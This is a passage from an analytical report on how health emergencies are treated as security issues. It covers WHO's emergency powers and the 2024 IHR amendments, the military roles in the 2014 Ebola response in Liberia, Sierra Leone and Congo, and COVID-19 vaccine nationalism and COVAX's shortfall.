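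That separation is more useful than the bar itself. AIDS was a catastrophe that called for drugs and clinics, and detaining infected Haitians at Guantánamo did nothing to stop it. The objection is also weaker than it looks, because most of the money for AIDS was probably provided for reasons other than the security argument. But a high bar would not have prevented the travel bans, because SARS, Ebola and COVID-19 all clear it easily. Limiting the measures used against a disease therefore matters more than limiting which diseases are called security threats.

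Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn of a further danger, the "emergency trap", in which powers that an institution improvises in one crisis become permanent and make the next alarm easier to raise. The powers WHO improvised in 2003 became formal in 2005, and it first used them in April 2009, for an influenza that turned out to be mild. Journalists and European parliamentarians accused WHO of exaggeration and criticized it for keeping its expert committee's membership secret. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen recommend legal checks and openness about how emergency decisions are made. The formal powers have not led to constant alarm, though. In 2014, WHO waited more than four months after Guinea confirmed Ebola before declaring an emergency, and critics accused it of acting too late.

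### Emergency powers at home

WHO had no say over what governments did to their own citizens during COVID-19. Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree from 30 March 2020 with no end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June, but also passed a law that made a new kind of health emergency easier to declare.

The Copenhagen School's contrast between emergency and normal politics describes Hungary fairly well but is a poorer fit for the many democracies that imposed severe lockdowns with time limits and parliamentary votes.

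### What the 2024 amendments changed

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of changes to the Regulations. Other governments added more than 300 proposals, and the member states adopted a much smaller package on 1 June 2024. It took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025.

The director-general can now declare a *pandemic emergency*, a higher level of alert for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. WHO's recommendations are still not binding at this level. Governments rejected a proposal for an earlier, milder alert, which might have let WHO give advice before an outbreak frightened countries into closing their borders.

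The amendments to the International Health Regulations changed the rule on travel bans very little. A state harmed by a ban could already ask for talks with the government that imposed it, and now the WHO director-general may help arrange them. A new committee will oversee how states apply the Regulations, but it cannot punish them. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* argues that the Regulations cannot be effective where governments restrict travel without public health evidence, and the amendments leave governments largely free to do so.

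The amendments do more for the country that reports. During an emergency, WHO must now work to remove barriers to vaccines, drugs and tests, which gives a poor country something to gain from an early declaration. But the states that own or make these products have to help only as far as their laws and resources allow. The amendments also create a mechanism to coordinate existing money but no new fund, so a country that loses its tourists after an honest report still has no claim to compensation.

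Eleven states rejected the amendments. Seven of them said their parliaments had to approve the changes first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty, although the United States had started the process and had wanted stronger means of enforcing the rules.

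## How soldiers came to fight Ebola in 2014

In 2014 the United States and Britain sent soldiers to West Africa to help fight Ebola, while dozens of governments were closing their borders to travellers from the region. The virus spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have just died of it. It killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone before the epidemic ended in 2016. Both governments had announced their plans before the Security Council voted in September 2014 to call the epidemic a threat to international peace and security, so the Council's decision was not the reason they sent soldiers.

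### Six months of warnings

On 23 March 2014 WHO reported that Guinea had told it of 49 Ebola cases, 29 of them fatal. Liberia confirmed its first two cases a week later, and in early April an infected person travelled from the countryside to the capital, Monrovia. Sierra Leone reported cases in late May. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, after the virus had reached Nigeria and two infected health workers had returned to the United States. Liberia had counted 294 deaths by then, according to Davies and Rushton (2016), in *Public health emergencies*, and 1,459 by the middle of September.

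The UN already had about 4,500 troops in Liberia as part of UNMIL, a peacekeeping mission that dated from the end of the country's civil war in 2003. UNMIL donated vehicles, trained some health workers and broadcast advice on its radio station. But it closed its facilities to the public and largely confined its troops to barracks, so Liberians lost medical services it had provided before the epidemic. The Philippines withdrew its 115 soldiers. In August the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, was still recommending that the UN keep shrinking the mission, and he changed his mind only at the end of the month.

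Davies and Rushton think UNMIL could have done more within its mandate. UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of Congo had provided transport and communications during an Ebola outbreak seven years earlier. But the two researchers doubt that UNMIL could have done a great deal more, because the countries that supplied its troops were worried about infection. Concern for peacekeepers' health, which the Council had used in 2000 to justify its interest in AIDS, kept peacekeepers in Liberia from helping much.

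Liberia's own army did act, but it made matters worse. West Point is a crowded slum on a peninsula in Monrovia, with an estimated 50,000 to 75,000 residents. In mid-August residents raided a school there that the government was using to hold suspected Ebola patients, and the patients fled. On 20 August soldiers and police sealed off the whole district, so people could not get out to work or buy food. When a crowd tried to break through, soldiers opened fire, and a 15-year-old boy, Shakie Kamara, died of his wounds. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. It is hard to see what the quarantine achieved, since journalists reported that residents had bribed their way out. UNMIL stayed out of the operation.

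On 2 September, three days after the quarantine ended, Joanne Liu told UN member states that only a military mobilisation could bring the epidemic under control. Liu was the international president of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that runs hospitals in war zones. MSF had never made such a request, and it normally keeps away from armies because its staff are safer if fighters see them as neutral. Liu wanted units trained for biological hazards, and she expected them to accept more risk than civilian agencies did. She also asked governments not to use soldiers for quarantine or crowd control.

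### What the Council did on 18 September

President Obama announced on 16 September that the United States would send about 3,000 troops, mainly to Liberia. The next day, Britain promised to support 700 treatment beds in Sierra Leone. On 18 September, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177.

The American representative said that 130 countries had co-sponsored Resolution 2177, more than any previous resolution, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The official text, which the UN reissued a day later, lists 134 (UN Security Council, 2014). Russia and China are both listed, though neither supported a general resolution on climate change seven years later. The Ebola resolution concerned one epidemic in three countries whose presidents had asked for help, and it gave the Council no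 lasting authority over health.

The UN Security Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak in Africa constituted "a threat to international peace and security". The Council has to make such a finding before it can use its Chapter VII powers. Burci and Quirin point out in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (2014) that the Council had never before made this finding about a disease outbreak as such. In 2000 it said only that AIDS might pose a risk to stability.

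But the Council put the finding in the preamble, gave no orders to any state and did not authorise force. In the numbered paragraphs, it called on governments to lift general travel and border restrictions, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. It also asked for field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff. Burci and Quirin, who both worked in WHO's legal office, doubted that enforcement powers would have been useful, because an epidemic offers no target for them. The legal scholar Ilja Richard Pavone concluded in *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2016) that the resolution brought attention and resources but was less revolutionary than many scholars had believed.

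The call to end travel restrictions had little visible effect on governments. Australia and Canada co-sponsored the resolution, but about six weeks later they stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries. The following spring, Rhymer and Speare found that dozens of states were still going against WHO's advice. But the Council's appeal probably helped keep some commercial flights running, and these brought in foreign doctors and medical supplies.

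So the Council mostly followed decisions that two of its permanent members, the United States and Britain, had already made. In July it had mentioned Ebola only briefly, in a press statement about West Africa. The American government, which held the Council's presidency in September, used the resolution to persuade other governments to contribute. Obama and his ambassador to the UN, Samantha Power, telephoned heads of state to ask for pledges, and governments announced new aid during the meeting. This was especially useful for Guinea, which neither the American nor the British mission covered. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the decisive audiences for the security claim had been in Washington and London, and the Council helped to present the claim to governments that had not yet committed anything.

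### The UN's emergency health mission

At the same meeting, Ban announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), the UN's first emergency health mission. The General Assembly approved it the next day. Its job was to bring the UN agencies working on Ebola under one structure and help them grow quickly, since Ban said the response had to become about twenty times larger. It had no troops and was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission.

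UNMEER disappointed many of the people it was meant to help. The UN had to set it up in the middle of an epidemic, under rules that slowed hiring and spending, and it put the headquarters in Ghana, outside the three affected countries. People working on the response in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, had hoped that UNMEER would take charge of everything governments had pledged. The British mission there was dismissive of UNMEER at first and preferred to work with parts of the Sierra Leonean government and with charities. Relations improved in 2015, after UNMEER strengthened its leadership in the country, but UNMEER closed that July.

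The political scientist Maryam Deloffre found that the security label had encouraged governments to cooperate, but the main donors still gave much of their aid directly to the affected countries. She also found that UNMEER concentrated on the medical work of containing the disease, although the Council had asked for attention to its wider social and economic effects. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance in 2015 advised against repeating this model. Adam Lupel and Michael Snyder, who evaluated UNMEER for the International Peace Institute, called the mission a groundbreaking experiment in The Global Observatory's *Reimagining Crisis Response* (2017). Their main lesson was that a crisis like this needs quick reactions and flexible operations, which a brand-new mission was badly placed to provide.

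### How the British mission came about

The decision to put soldiers at the centre of Sierra Leone's response started with fewer than ten people in Freetown, including aid workers, British officials, and British and Sierra Leonean army officers. In *Securitising public health emergencies*, Boland, Mayhew and Balabanova (2023) reconstructed what happened from interviews with 110 people who had worked on the response.

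The group's first concern was the bodies of the dead, which remain highly infectious and were lying uncollected for a week or more. Many charities had evacuated their staff, and those that stayed were overwhelmed. The national army had more than 10,000 people, and a large contingent was free because its peacekeeping deployments had been cancelled over other countries' fears of Ebola. The group therefore designed a call centre where soldiers would send out ambulances and burial teams.

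The group's members planned from the start to extend the burial system to the whole response. One aid worker called this "a coup" against the health ministry. Neither the ministry nor WHO, which jointly ran the existing Ebola centre, knew about the meetings. Once the burial system was working, the group showed it to President Ernest Bai Koroma and suggested running everything that way. He agreed, but wanted Sierra Leoneans to be in charge. In mid-October a National Ebola Response Centre under the defence minister replaced the civilian one, and soldiers and civilians then ran similar centres in nearly every district.

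Officials in London were deciding whether to isolate Sierra Leone or help it. They worried about travel between the two countries because many Sierra Leoneans live in London. One official recalled that they came to think of Britain's border, in public health terms, as lying in Sierra Leone. At the end of August Liu met Obama and then the British prime minister, David Cameron, and MSF told Cameron it was about to ask publicly for military help. Civil servants went into a meeting to consider a treatment centre of about 50 beds and left with Cameron's instruction to provide 600 and to treat Ebola as a genuine threat to Britain.

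This is probably the clearest case in the disease record of a security argument changing the size and form of a response. Cameron accepted that Britain was in danger, the plan grew twelvefold, and officials concluded that only the armed forces could deliver it. The case also fits the Copenhagen School's worry about emergency politics, because a few people made the decision in private and neither parliament had a real say. However, the account depends on anonymous witnesses, some of whom were describing their own success, and Boland and colleagues could not cross-check all of it. Cameron may also have acted partly to get ahead of MSF's public appeal.

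Sierra Leone's army looked like the obvious choice partly because of earlier spending. Britain had helped to disband and rebuild it after the civil war ended in 2002, and British officers had trained it ever since. In the 2013 budget, when the country was at peace, the health ministry received about a third as much money as the army. A government that has funded its security agencies for decades but barely funded its AI regulator might face a similar choice in an AI emergency.

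### What the American troops built

The American effort, Operation United Assistance, was larger and is easier to criticise. The United States planned to build 17 treatment units in Liberia and train thousands of health workers. The military deployment cost $360 million, excluding the cost of building, staffing and running the units, according to a New York Times report summarised in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. The troops built 11 units, or ten by some counts. All but one opened after 22 December, when new cases had already fallen so far that officials were discussing closing units that other organisations had built. The 11 units treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and nine treated none.

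Francis Kateh, a doctor who helped lead Liberia's response, said he had known that most of the units might never receive a patient, but that by then nobody could stop the programme. Jeremy Konyndyk, who ran the Ebola response for the US Agency for International Development, defended the decision, saying that beds had seemed the way to win, based on earlier outbreaks and the available models. He also compared the units to fire stations, which a country needs even though nobody knows where a fire will start.

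Konyndyk's defence is reasonable for the decision in September, when cases were doubling about every three weeks, but weaker for the later months. A unit that takes months to build can't keep up with an epidemic that changes within weeks. The Americans cancelled several of the 17 units, but they could have cut the programme further.

The deployment cost nearly $13 million for each of 28 patients, but that measure is unfair because the soldiers also did other work. When they arrived, most ports along the coast were blocking transport to Liberia and only one or two airlines still flew there. The US Air Force set up a supply line from Senegal, which Tom Kirsch, a disaster specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought was probably the most important part of the military's work. The United States also sent mobile laboratories, which cut the time for an Ebola test from days to a few hours, and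 its civilian disease agency helped set up systems for tracking cases. The government trained only a fraction of the health workers it had promised to train. In all, the United States spent $939 million on the epidemic, about a third of it on the military, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. Helped Beat Back Ebola*.

The operation helped mostly through work that armies do anyway, such as moving supplies and keeping a route open. It included very little of the direct medical care that Liu had asked for.

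### What people in Sierra Leone thought of the soldiers

The British military did not treat many patients either. Ministers had limited the risks soldiers could take, so army medics did not staff treatment centres on the scale MSF had expected. The army built centres for others to run. It also ran a unit for health workers who caught the virus, and the air force could fly infected foreigners to Britain.

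*The political economy of expedience* (Boland, 2023), a second article based on the same 110 interviews, reports that these guarantees had a large effect, although few people ever needed them. Charities had been reluctant to send staff to a country where they could not rely on good medical care. One aid worker said the presence of British troops suddenly made foreign agencies feel more confident, even if the troops did nothing. The two armies also trained 4,200 Sierra Leoneans to protect themselves from infection, though some nurses and doctors resented being told to avoid touching patients.

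Most interviewees thought the military had helped, and only 13 had a negative view overall. Interviewees most often praised how well the soldiers worked with civilians, followed by their skill in planning and organisation. A senior Sierra Leonean official said that before the soldiers came, doctors had been up at three in the morning looking for ambulance fuel. The official said critics of militarization should try telling a mother that her child would die because they did not want to send a soldier.

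The complaints were about power. Several people said that a ministry that lost control of the response also lost the chance to learn from it, and so would be no better prepared for the next epidemic. One Sierra Leonean official said that volunteers had been fighting Ebola in their own villages without pay, then saw the new centres hire other people for paid work. All six paramount chiefs (traditional local rulers) who gave interviews felt that they had too little support, yet the government expected them to fine poor villagers who broke the Ebola rules.

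Views of coercion were more evenly divided. Soldiers guarded the homes of people who had been in contact with a patient to make sure they stayed inside for 21 days. Forty-one of the people interviewed thought this necessary and helpful, and 35 thought it inappropriate or harmful. Eleven recalled soldiers threatening force or allegedly abusing civilians. Nobody shot into a crowd, as soldiers had at West Point, but this was still an exceptional measure imposed on people who had no part in the decision.

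These interviews probably make the intervention look somewhat better than it was. Nearly everyone interviewed had worked on the response, as had the interviewer, and the researchers chose districts that the epidemic reached late, when organisers had more money and experience. Families who spent three weeks under guard might have answered differently. No one can measure how many lives the soldiers saved, because soldiers and civilians did the work together, and some scholars think that changes villagers made themselves did more to end the epidemic. In Liberia, the American units clearly arrived too late to have caused the fall in cases.

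A team led by Adam Kamradt-Scott of the University of Sydney reached a broadly similar view in *Saving Lives*, a 2015 report based on research in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The team found that people generally welcomed the foreign soldiers, and that the help came late.

Some of the emergency arrangements outlasted the epidemic. The national centre closed at the start of 2016 and the health ministry regained its role, but half the members of Sierra Leone's new infectious disease team came from the army. The army was again heavily involved in the response to COVID-19. In Britain, an internal defence ministry document recommended that governments always consider sending military planners to disasters of this kind.

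### Armed escorts in eastern Congo

Sierra Leone and Liberia had been at peace for more than a decade when Ebola arrived in 2014. In August 2018, by contrast, the Congolese government declared an outbreak in North Kivu, an eastern province where dozens of armed groups were fighting one another and the army. It became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record and killed nearly 2,300 people before it ended in June 2020. On 30 October 2018 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2439, which condemned attacks on health workers and demanded safe access for them. Unlike in 2014, the Council did not declare the outbreak itself a threat to international peace. It was concerned about the fighting, which was stopping responders from doing their work.

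In April 2019 gunmen killed Richard Mouzoko, a Cameroonian epidemiologist working for WHO, at a hospital in Butembo. Because of such dangers, health teams often travelled with soldiers, police or UN peacekeepers. But many people in North Kivu feared the army as much as the rebels, and a vaccinator who arrived with soldiers seemed to be on the government's side in the war. In some places the police also forced people to comply with health measures. Journalists later reported that responders had paid security forces, and sometimes militias, for protection, which gave armed men a reason to want the epidemic to last.

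Mistrust grew when the government used the epidemic for what looked like political ends. In December 2018 it excluded Butembo and the nearby city of Beni, where the opposition was strong, from the presidential election, citing Ebola and insecurity. Protesters in Beni then attacked an Ebola centre. In February 2019 attackers set fire to two MSF treatment centres in and around Butembo, and MSF suspended its work there. In March, Liu, who had called for soldiers in 2014, said that using the police to enforce health measures was unethical and counterproductive. She had taken the same view of quarantines in West Africa, so this was less of a reversal than it seems.

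The escorts did not create the mistrust. In September 2018, only weeks into the outbreak, Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed people in Beni and Butembo. About a quarter did not believe that Ebola was real, and fewer than a third trusted the local authorities to act in their interest. Nobody knows how many more people would have accepted vaccination if the teams had come unarmed, or how many more health workers would have died. Congo had an effective vaccine, which West Africa had lacked for most of its epidemic, and health workers gave it to some 300,000 people. The outbreak still took almost two years to end, most likely because of the violence and mistrust around the response.

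## Why countries hoarded COVID-19 vaccines and COVAX fell short

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, there was no vaccine against it. Wealthy governments treated the search for one as a national emergency, and companies produced several within a year. The same governments used advance purchases and export limits to secure doses for their own populations first, a practice critics called *vaccine nationalism*. International health organisations set up COVAX to share out the vaccines, but it delivered fewer than 1 billion doses in 2021, against a target of 2 billion.

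### What Operation Warp Speed bought

President Trump declared a national emergency in March 2020 and called himself a wartime president. In May he announced Operation Warp Speed, a vaccine programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the programme as a partnership between the health and defense departments. Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, ran it with an army general, Gustave Perna.

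Vaccines normally take many years to develop, partly because companies take one step at a time. They test a candidate on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds, then tens of thousands, and usually put off large-scale production until they expect regulators to approve it. Most candidates fail, so working in this order limits how much money companies lose. Under Warp Speed, the government took on much of the financial risk, so companies could overlap the steps. GAO found that they ran some trial phases at the same time and started large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money it had spent on unusable doses.

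The programme also spread its risk by backing six vaccines, two based on each of three technologies. The first technology used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a piece of the virus, and no regulator had ever approved such a vaccine for general use. The second used a harmless carrier virus, and the third used a manufactured protein. Officials signed some of the contracts under a legal authority meant for defence prototypes, which exempted those contracts from most of the usual purchasing rules.

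By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $18 billion to Operation Warp Speed. American regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December and the Moderna vaccine a week later, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The fastest earlier vaccine was probably the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years to develop. Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released fewer than 70 million by the end of that month.

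It is hard to say how much Warp Speed accelerated vaccine development. Pfizer took no U.S. government money for development, although it had an American order worth nearly $2 billion, and its German partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government. Warp Speed contributed more clearly to Moderna's vaccine, which U.S. government scientists helped design and the U.S. government paid to test and manufacture. Both messenger RNA vaccines also drew on decades of earlier research.

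No one can show that the language of war was needed to fund the US vaccine programme. A disease that had closed schools and businesses across the country would have attracted a great deal of money anyway. The emergency framing is easier to see in how the programme was designed, with army logistics, defence contracts and the aim of supplying Americans.

### How rich countries got to the front of the queue

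The contracts that governments used to speed up vaccine development also determined who received the first doses. In an advance purchase agreement, a government commits money to a vaccine that does not yet exist, and the company promises it a set number of doses if the vaccine works. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that by August 2020 the United States had signed deals with at least six developers for 800 million doses. By March 2021 it had secured at least 1.2 billion, for a population of about 330 million. Britain ordered more than five doses per person.

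Governments could hoard vaccines without intending to. Officials expected some vaccines to fail, so they ordered from several companies at once, each time enough to cover much of their population. Most of the leading vaccines then worked. Each government's orders were sensible on their own, but together they claimed much of what factories could produce in the first half of 2021.

A contract was worth more if it secured early delivery. The United States could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers. Britain relied on signing early. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said in January 2021 that Britain had asked to receive its doses first, and that this was fair because it had signed first. In its contract with the European Union, AstraZeneca promised only its best reasonable efforts,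 and the EU sued when deliveries fell far short.

Governments could also stop vaccines from leaving the country. The United States exported hardly any doses in the first months of 2021, though it never announced an export ban. It held tens of millions of AstraZeneca doses that its regulator had not authorised, and in March it agreed to lend about 4 million of them to Mexico and Canada. Foreign manufacturers complained that they were short of filters and other materials because suppliers were serving American factories first. Cooper and colleagues report that the United States was widely perceived to have held back global production in this way, though a perception is weaker evidence than a count of delayed shipments.

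From the end of January 2021, the European Union required companies to get permission before exporting vaccines, and in March Italy used the rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. But European governments approved almost every other request, and shipments to the poorer countries in COVAX were exempt. By October the EU had exported more than a billion doses. Its rule was more visible than the American arrangements but did far less to keep doses at home.

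How many vaccine doses a country exported depended heavily on the severity of its own epidemic. China had very few cases in 2021 and sold or donated more than a billion doses abroad. India also exported tens of millions early in the year, until its hospitals began to fill.

### COVAX and its rich customers

COVAX began in April 2020, led by WHO; the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research; and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Gavi handled the purchasing and later commissioned Cooper and colleagues to evaluate COVAX. COVAX's designers wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2009 influenza pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the vaccine and poor countries had to wait for what was left. That pandemic was mild, so governments evidently put their own countries first even without much alarm.

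COVAX was a plan for rich and poor countries to buy vaccines together. Gavi would pool their orders, sign contracts with many manufacturers, and share out the vaccines that worked in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20 per cent of its people, roughly the number needed to cover health workers, the elderly and the seriously ill. Donors would pay for the doses of 92 lower-income economies. Richer countries would pay for their own and could order enough for up to half of their populations.

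Rich countries joined COVAX as insurance in case the vaccines they had ordered for themselves failed. Poor countries joined because it gave them a buyer large enough for manufacturers to take seriously, and cash sooner than aid budgets could provide it. Money from the richer members paid for most of COVAX's first order from Pfizer.

But the insurance was worth little to the countries with the most money. By the time Gavi had settled the design, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had all indicated that they would not buy through COVAX. Gavi's staff knew that rich countries would also make their own deals, but did not foresee how quickly those deals would come or how much of the supply they would cover. COVAX hoped to become the buyer for the whole world, which led it to overestimate its influence over manufacturers.

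The rich countries that did join COVAX won concessions that Britain had pushed for. Members that paid for themselves could opt for the right to decline particular vaccines. They could also aim for higher coverage than the subsidised countries, which many people thought unfair. In June 2021 Britain received about 530,000 doses from COVAX, when it had already vaccinated most of its adults and COVAX had very little to send to Africa.

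Poorer countries had almost no say in COVAX's design. A small group of staff, donors and industry representatives worked it out within months, and Gavi defended this by saying that consulting everyone would have taken too long. Emergencies often involve this trade-off between speed and consultation. Cooper and colleagues think that using such a small group probably contributed to the scheme's optimistic assumptions, since people from countries that had waited for vaccines before might have doubted that rich governments would hold back from hoarding.

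### India's halt, and what COVAX delivered

By the end of 2020 COVAX had only two binding contracts, one with AstraZeneca and one with the Serum Institute of India, a private company that makes more vaccine doses than any other. The Serum Institute was due to supply 64 per cent of the doses in COVAX's first three rounds of allocation, which covered the first five months of 2021. AstraZeneca, whose vaccine the Serum Institute was also making, was due to supply another 30 per cent.

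COVAX started well. Its first international delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, less than three months after vaccinations began in Britain, whereas poor countries have typically waited years for new vaccines. But then a second wave of infections overwhelmed India's hospitals, and the government halted vaccine exports in April. Most of the Serum Institute's doses that year went to people in India.

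Cooper and colleagues consider the bet on the Serum Institute reasonable, because it was experienced and cheap, and no other manufacturer was clearly able to supply comparable amounts. Gavi and the Gates Foundation had paid to expand the institute's factories so that it could supply poor countries. That investment helped India, itself a lower-income country, vaccinate more of its people than it otherwise could have, but it did much less for the African countries that were counting on it.

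After the halt, COVAX signed contracts with Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and several others, but some had no approved vaccine yet and others delivered slowly. Several people the evaluators interviewed suspected that manufacturers were serving richer customers first. COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 for a Pfizer dose, while rich countries paid an average of $20.85. No company has admitted to favouring richer customers, and research delays and legal negotiations also slowed deliveries. Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, so it could do little when doses came late.

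People inside COVAX disagree about whether a shortage of cash was the problem. COVAX only began raising money for the poorer countries in July 2020, two months after Warp Speed's launch, and Gavi's rules barred it from signing a binding contract before it had the money. But some senior staff told the evaluators that no finished deal ever had to wait for funds, and COVAX reached its large agreements with several leading manufacturers months after it had the money. More cash in mid-2020 would probably have helped a little, but it's doubtful that COVAX could have outbid governments that were prepared to pay almost anything.

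India's halt was the immediate cause of the shortfall, but it did so much damage because rich countries' contracts had left COVAX with few other suppliers.

Donations filled part of the gap. Rich countries with more vaccine than they could use began to offer it to COVAX, which had made no plans for handling gifts. For each donation, Gavi, the donor and the manufacturer had to agree on terms such as who would be liable for side effects. Some doses arrived so close to their expiry dates that countries refused them. The United States was the largest single source, agreeing in June 2021 to supply 500 million Pfizer doses and doubling the figure in September. Some of these doses were gifts, and COVAX paid for the rest.

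COVAX therefore delivered less than half of what it had planned for 2021. It came closer to its target for lower-income countries, delivering 833 million of a planned 950 million doses, but most arrived in the last months of the year. Low-income countries had few alternatives, and COVAX supplied 79 per cent of the doses they received in 2021.

The shortage turned into a surplus in 2022. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which the organisations behind COVAX commissioned, reports that the share of people who had completed a first course in the 92 subsidised economies rose from 28 per cent in January to 52 per cent in November. By then many people had already caught the virus and fewer wanted the vaccine. Governments were also under pressure to use doses before they expired, which made it harder to focus on people at high risk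 or in remote places.

By the time COVAX closed on 31 December 2023, it had delivered 1.97 billion doses to 146 countries, including 1.76 billion to 87 lower-income members, according to Gavi (2023). Two-dose coverage in the lower-income economies had reached 57 per cent, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. Gavi also estimates that COVAX's doses averted 2.7 million deaths in those economies, though it is assessing its own work. Down To Earth (2023), an Indian magazine, cited a report in *The Lancet* that COVAX still had billions of dollars unspent. In early 2021 it could not have bought many more doses with that money, and by 2023 few countries wanted them.

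### The Security Council's late resolution

COVAX could only ask governments to share vaccines, while the UN Security Council has the power to make decisions that bind them. In 2014, the Council responded to Ebola within days of an American request. On 23 March 2020, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire so that people in war zones could get medical help, and asked the Council to support him. The Council took more than three months to adopt its first resolution on COVID-19.

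The United States and China delayed the Security Council. According to *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, a legal analysis in ESIL Reflections, they disagreed about the source of the virus and what to call it, and the Trump administration was attacking WHO's handling of the pandemic. China wanted the resolution to mention WHO, and the United States, which was preparing to leave it, refused. The final text avoided the dispute by leaving WHO out, as UN News (2020) noted.

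The UN Security Council (2020) unanimously adopted Resolution 2532 on 1 July. The resolution called for an immediate end to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, but allowed operations against groups such as Islamic State to continue. Negri's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532* quotes the Council's finding that the pandemic was "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". This was milder than the Council's description of Ebola as an actual threat, although COVID-19 had already killed about 500,000 people, more than forty times as many as the West African Ebola epidemic.

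A month later, Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) judged that the ceasefire appeal had had little effect. Some armed groups had declared truces after Guterres spoke in March, and the Council might have encouraged more of them if it had acted then. But fighters had many reasons to ignore the appeal, so the delay probably did less harm than it seemed to at the time.

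The resolution did not address vaccine sharing, since no vaccines existed yet. In February 2021 the Council adopted Resolution 2565, which invited developed countries to donate doses but did not require them to. The Council was unlikely to go further, because four of its five permanent members had developed their own vaccines and the fifth, France, was buying through the European Union. A security claim can persuade the Council to act against an outsider, but an order to share vaccines would have applied to the permanent members, who could veto it.

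### How many lives wider sharing would have saved

Two groups of researchers have used models to estimate the harm caused by unequal vaccine supply. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, simulated the epidemic in 185 countries and territories. They adjusted their model until it reproduced each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. They then reran it with more vaccine or with none.

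Vaccines prevented an estimated 19.8 million deaths in the year to 8 December 2021. If every subsidised country had fully vaccinated 20 per cent of its eligible population by then, as COVAX intended, an estimated 156,900 more people would have survived (95 per cent credible interval 147,800 to 165,400), about half of them in low-income countries. If every country had reached WHO's higher goal of 40 per cent, the figure would have been 599,300 (577,700 to 622,400).

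These intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so the researchers had to rely on another model's estimates of excess mortality. The vaccines that low-income countries received prevented about 180,000 deaths if those estimates are correct, but only about 20,000 if the official counts of COVID-19 deaths are correct.

The 156,900 figure also includes deaths that hoarding did not cause, because some countries missed the target through weak health systems or public distrust. On the other hand, Watson and colleagues scaled up each country's vaccinations on its actual timetable. Many poor countries received most of their doses late in the year, so the estimate leaves out the benefit of getting them sooner.

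*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimates what would have happened if the same global supply of vaccine had been distributed differently. In its most generous scenario, 152 countries pooled all their vaccine from the start of 2021 and divided it according to how many people in each remained unvaccinated. This would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year, with deaths falling by 39 per cent in low-income countries and rising by 22 per cent in high-income ones.

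In the model, the global death rate falls nearly three times as much if rich countries keep their restrictions for longer to make up for having less vaccine. This result is less reliable because Moore and colleagues assumed that more transmissible variants appear as total infections rise, so in their model Delta never arises if infections stay low enough. But the earliest known Delta samples come from India in October 2020, before any country had begun mass vaccination. Sharing vaccines might have slowed Delta's spread but could not have prevented it from appearing.

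Their model is more useful for comparing when rich countries could share vaccines. Most of the benefit came from sharing early, either from the start or once rich countries had vaccinated their over-65s. Sharing only after offering everyone at home two doses brought small gains, because many people in poor countries had already caught the virus.

### The case for vaccinating one's own citizens first

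Governments have duties to their own citizens that they do not have to everyone, because they tax them, answer to them at elections, and are often the only institutions able to protect them. The most persuasive example is India in April 2021, when hospitals were running out of oxygen and continuing to export vaccines would have sent away protection that the country's own people urgently needed.

Defenders of national priority can also argue that it encouraged governments to invest. Companies began manufacturing early because governments had taken on the risk, and governments might not have spent $18 billion on vaccines to be shared equally among countries. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in a year. At that rate, if national programmes brought the vaccines forward by even a month or two, they may have saved more lives than were lost to unequal distribution.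 Any government that pays to develop a valuable technology, such as an advanced AI system, can make the same argument for having it first.

Nobody knows how many months the spending saved, though, and the argument justifies the spending much better than keeping the surplus doses. Warp Speed would have worked just as well if its contracts had provided for releasing doses the country turned out not to need. Congress approved $4 billion for Gavi's COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, so American politicians were willing to pay for other countries' vaccines once they had provided for Americans.

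When countries put their own people first, they can also weaken the incentive to invest. Gavi and the Gates Foundation paid for factories in India and then lost access to much of the output. Anyone who expects export bans will be reluctant to pay for production abroad. Cooper and colleagues report that the delays increased interest in regional purchasing schemes. Several smaller buyers may be less exposed to one country's decisions, but each has less bargaining power.

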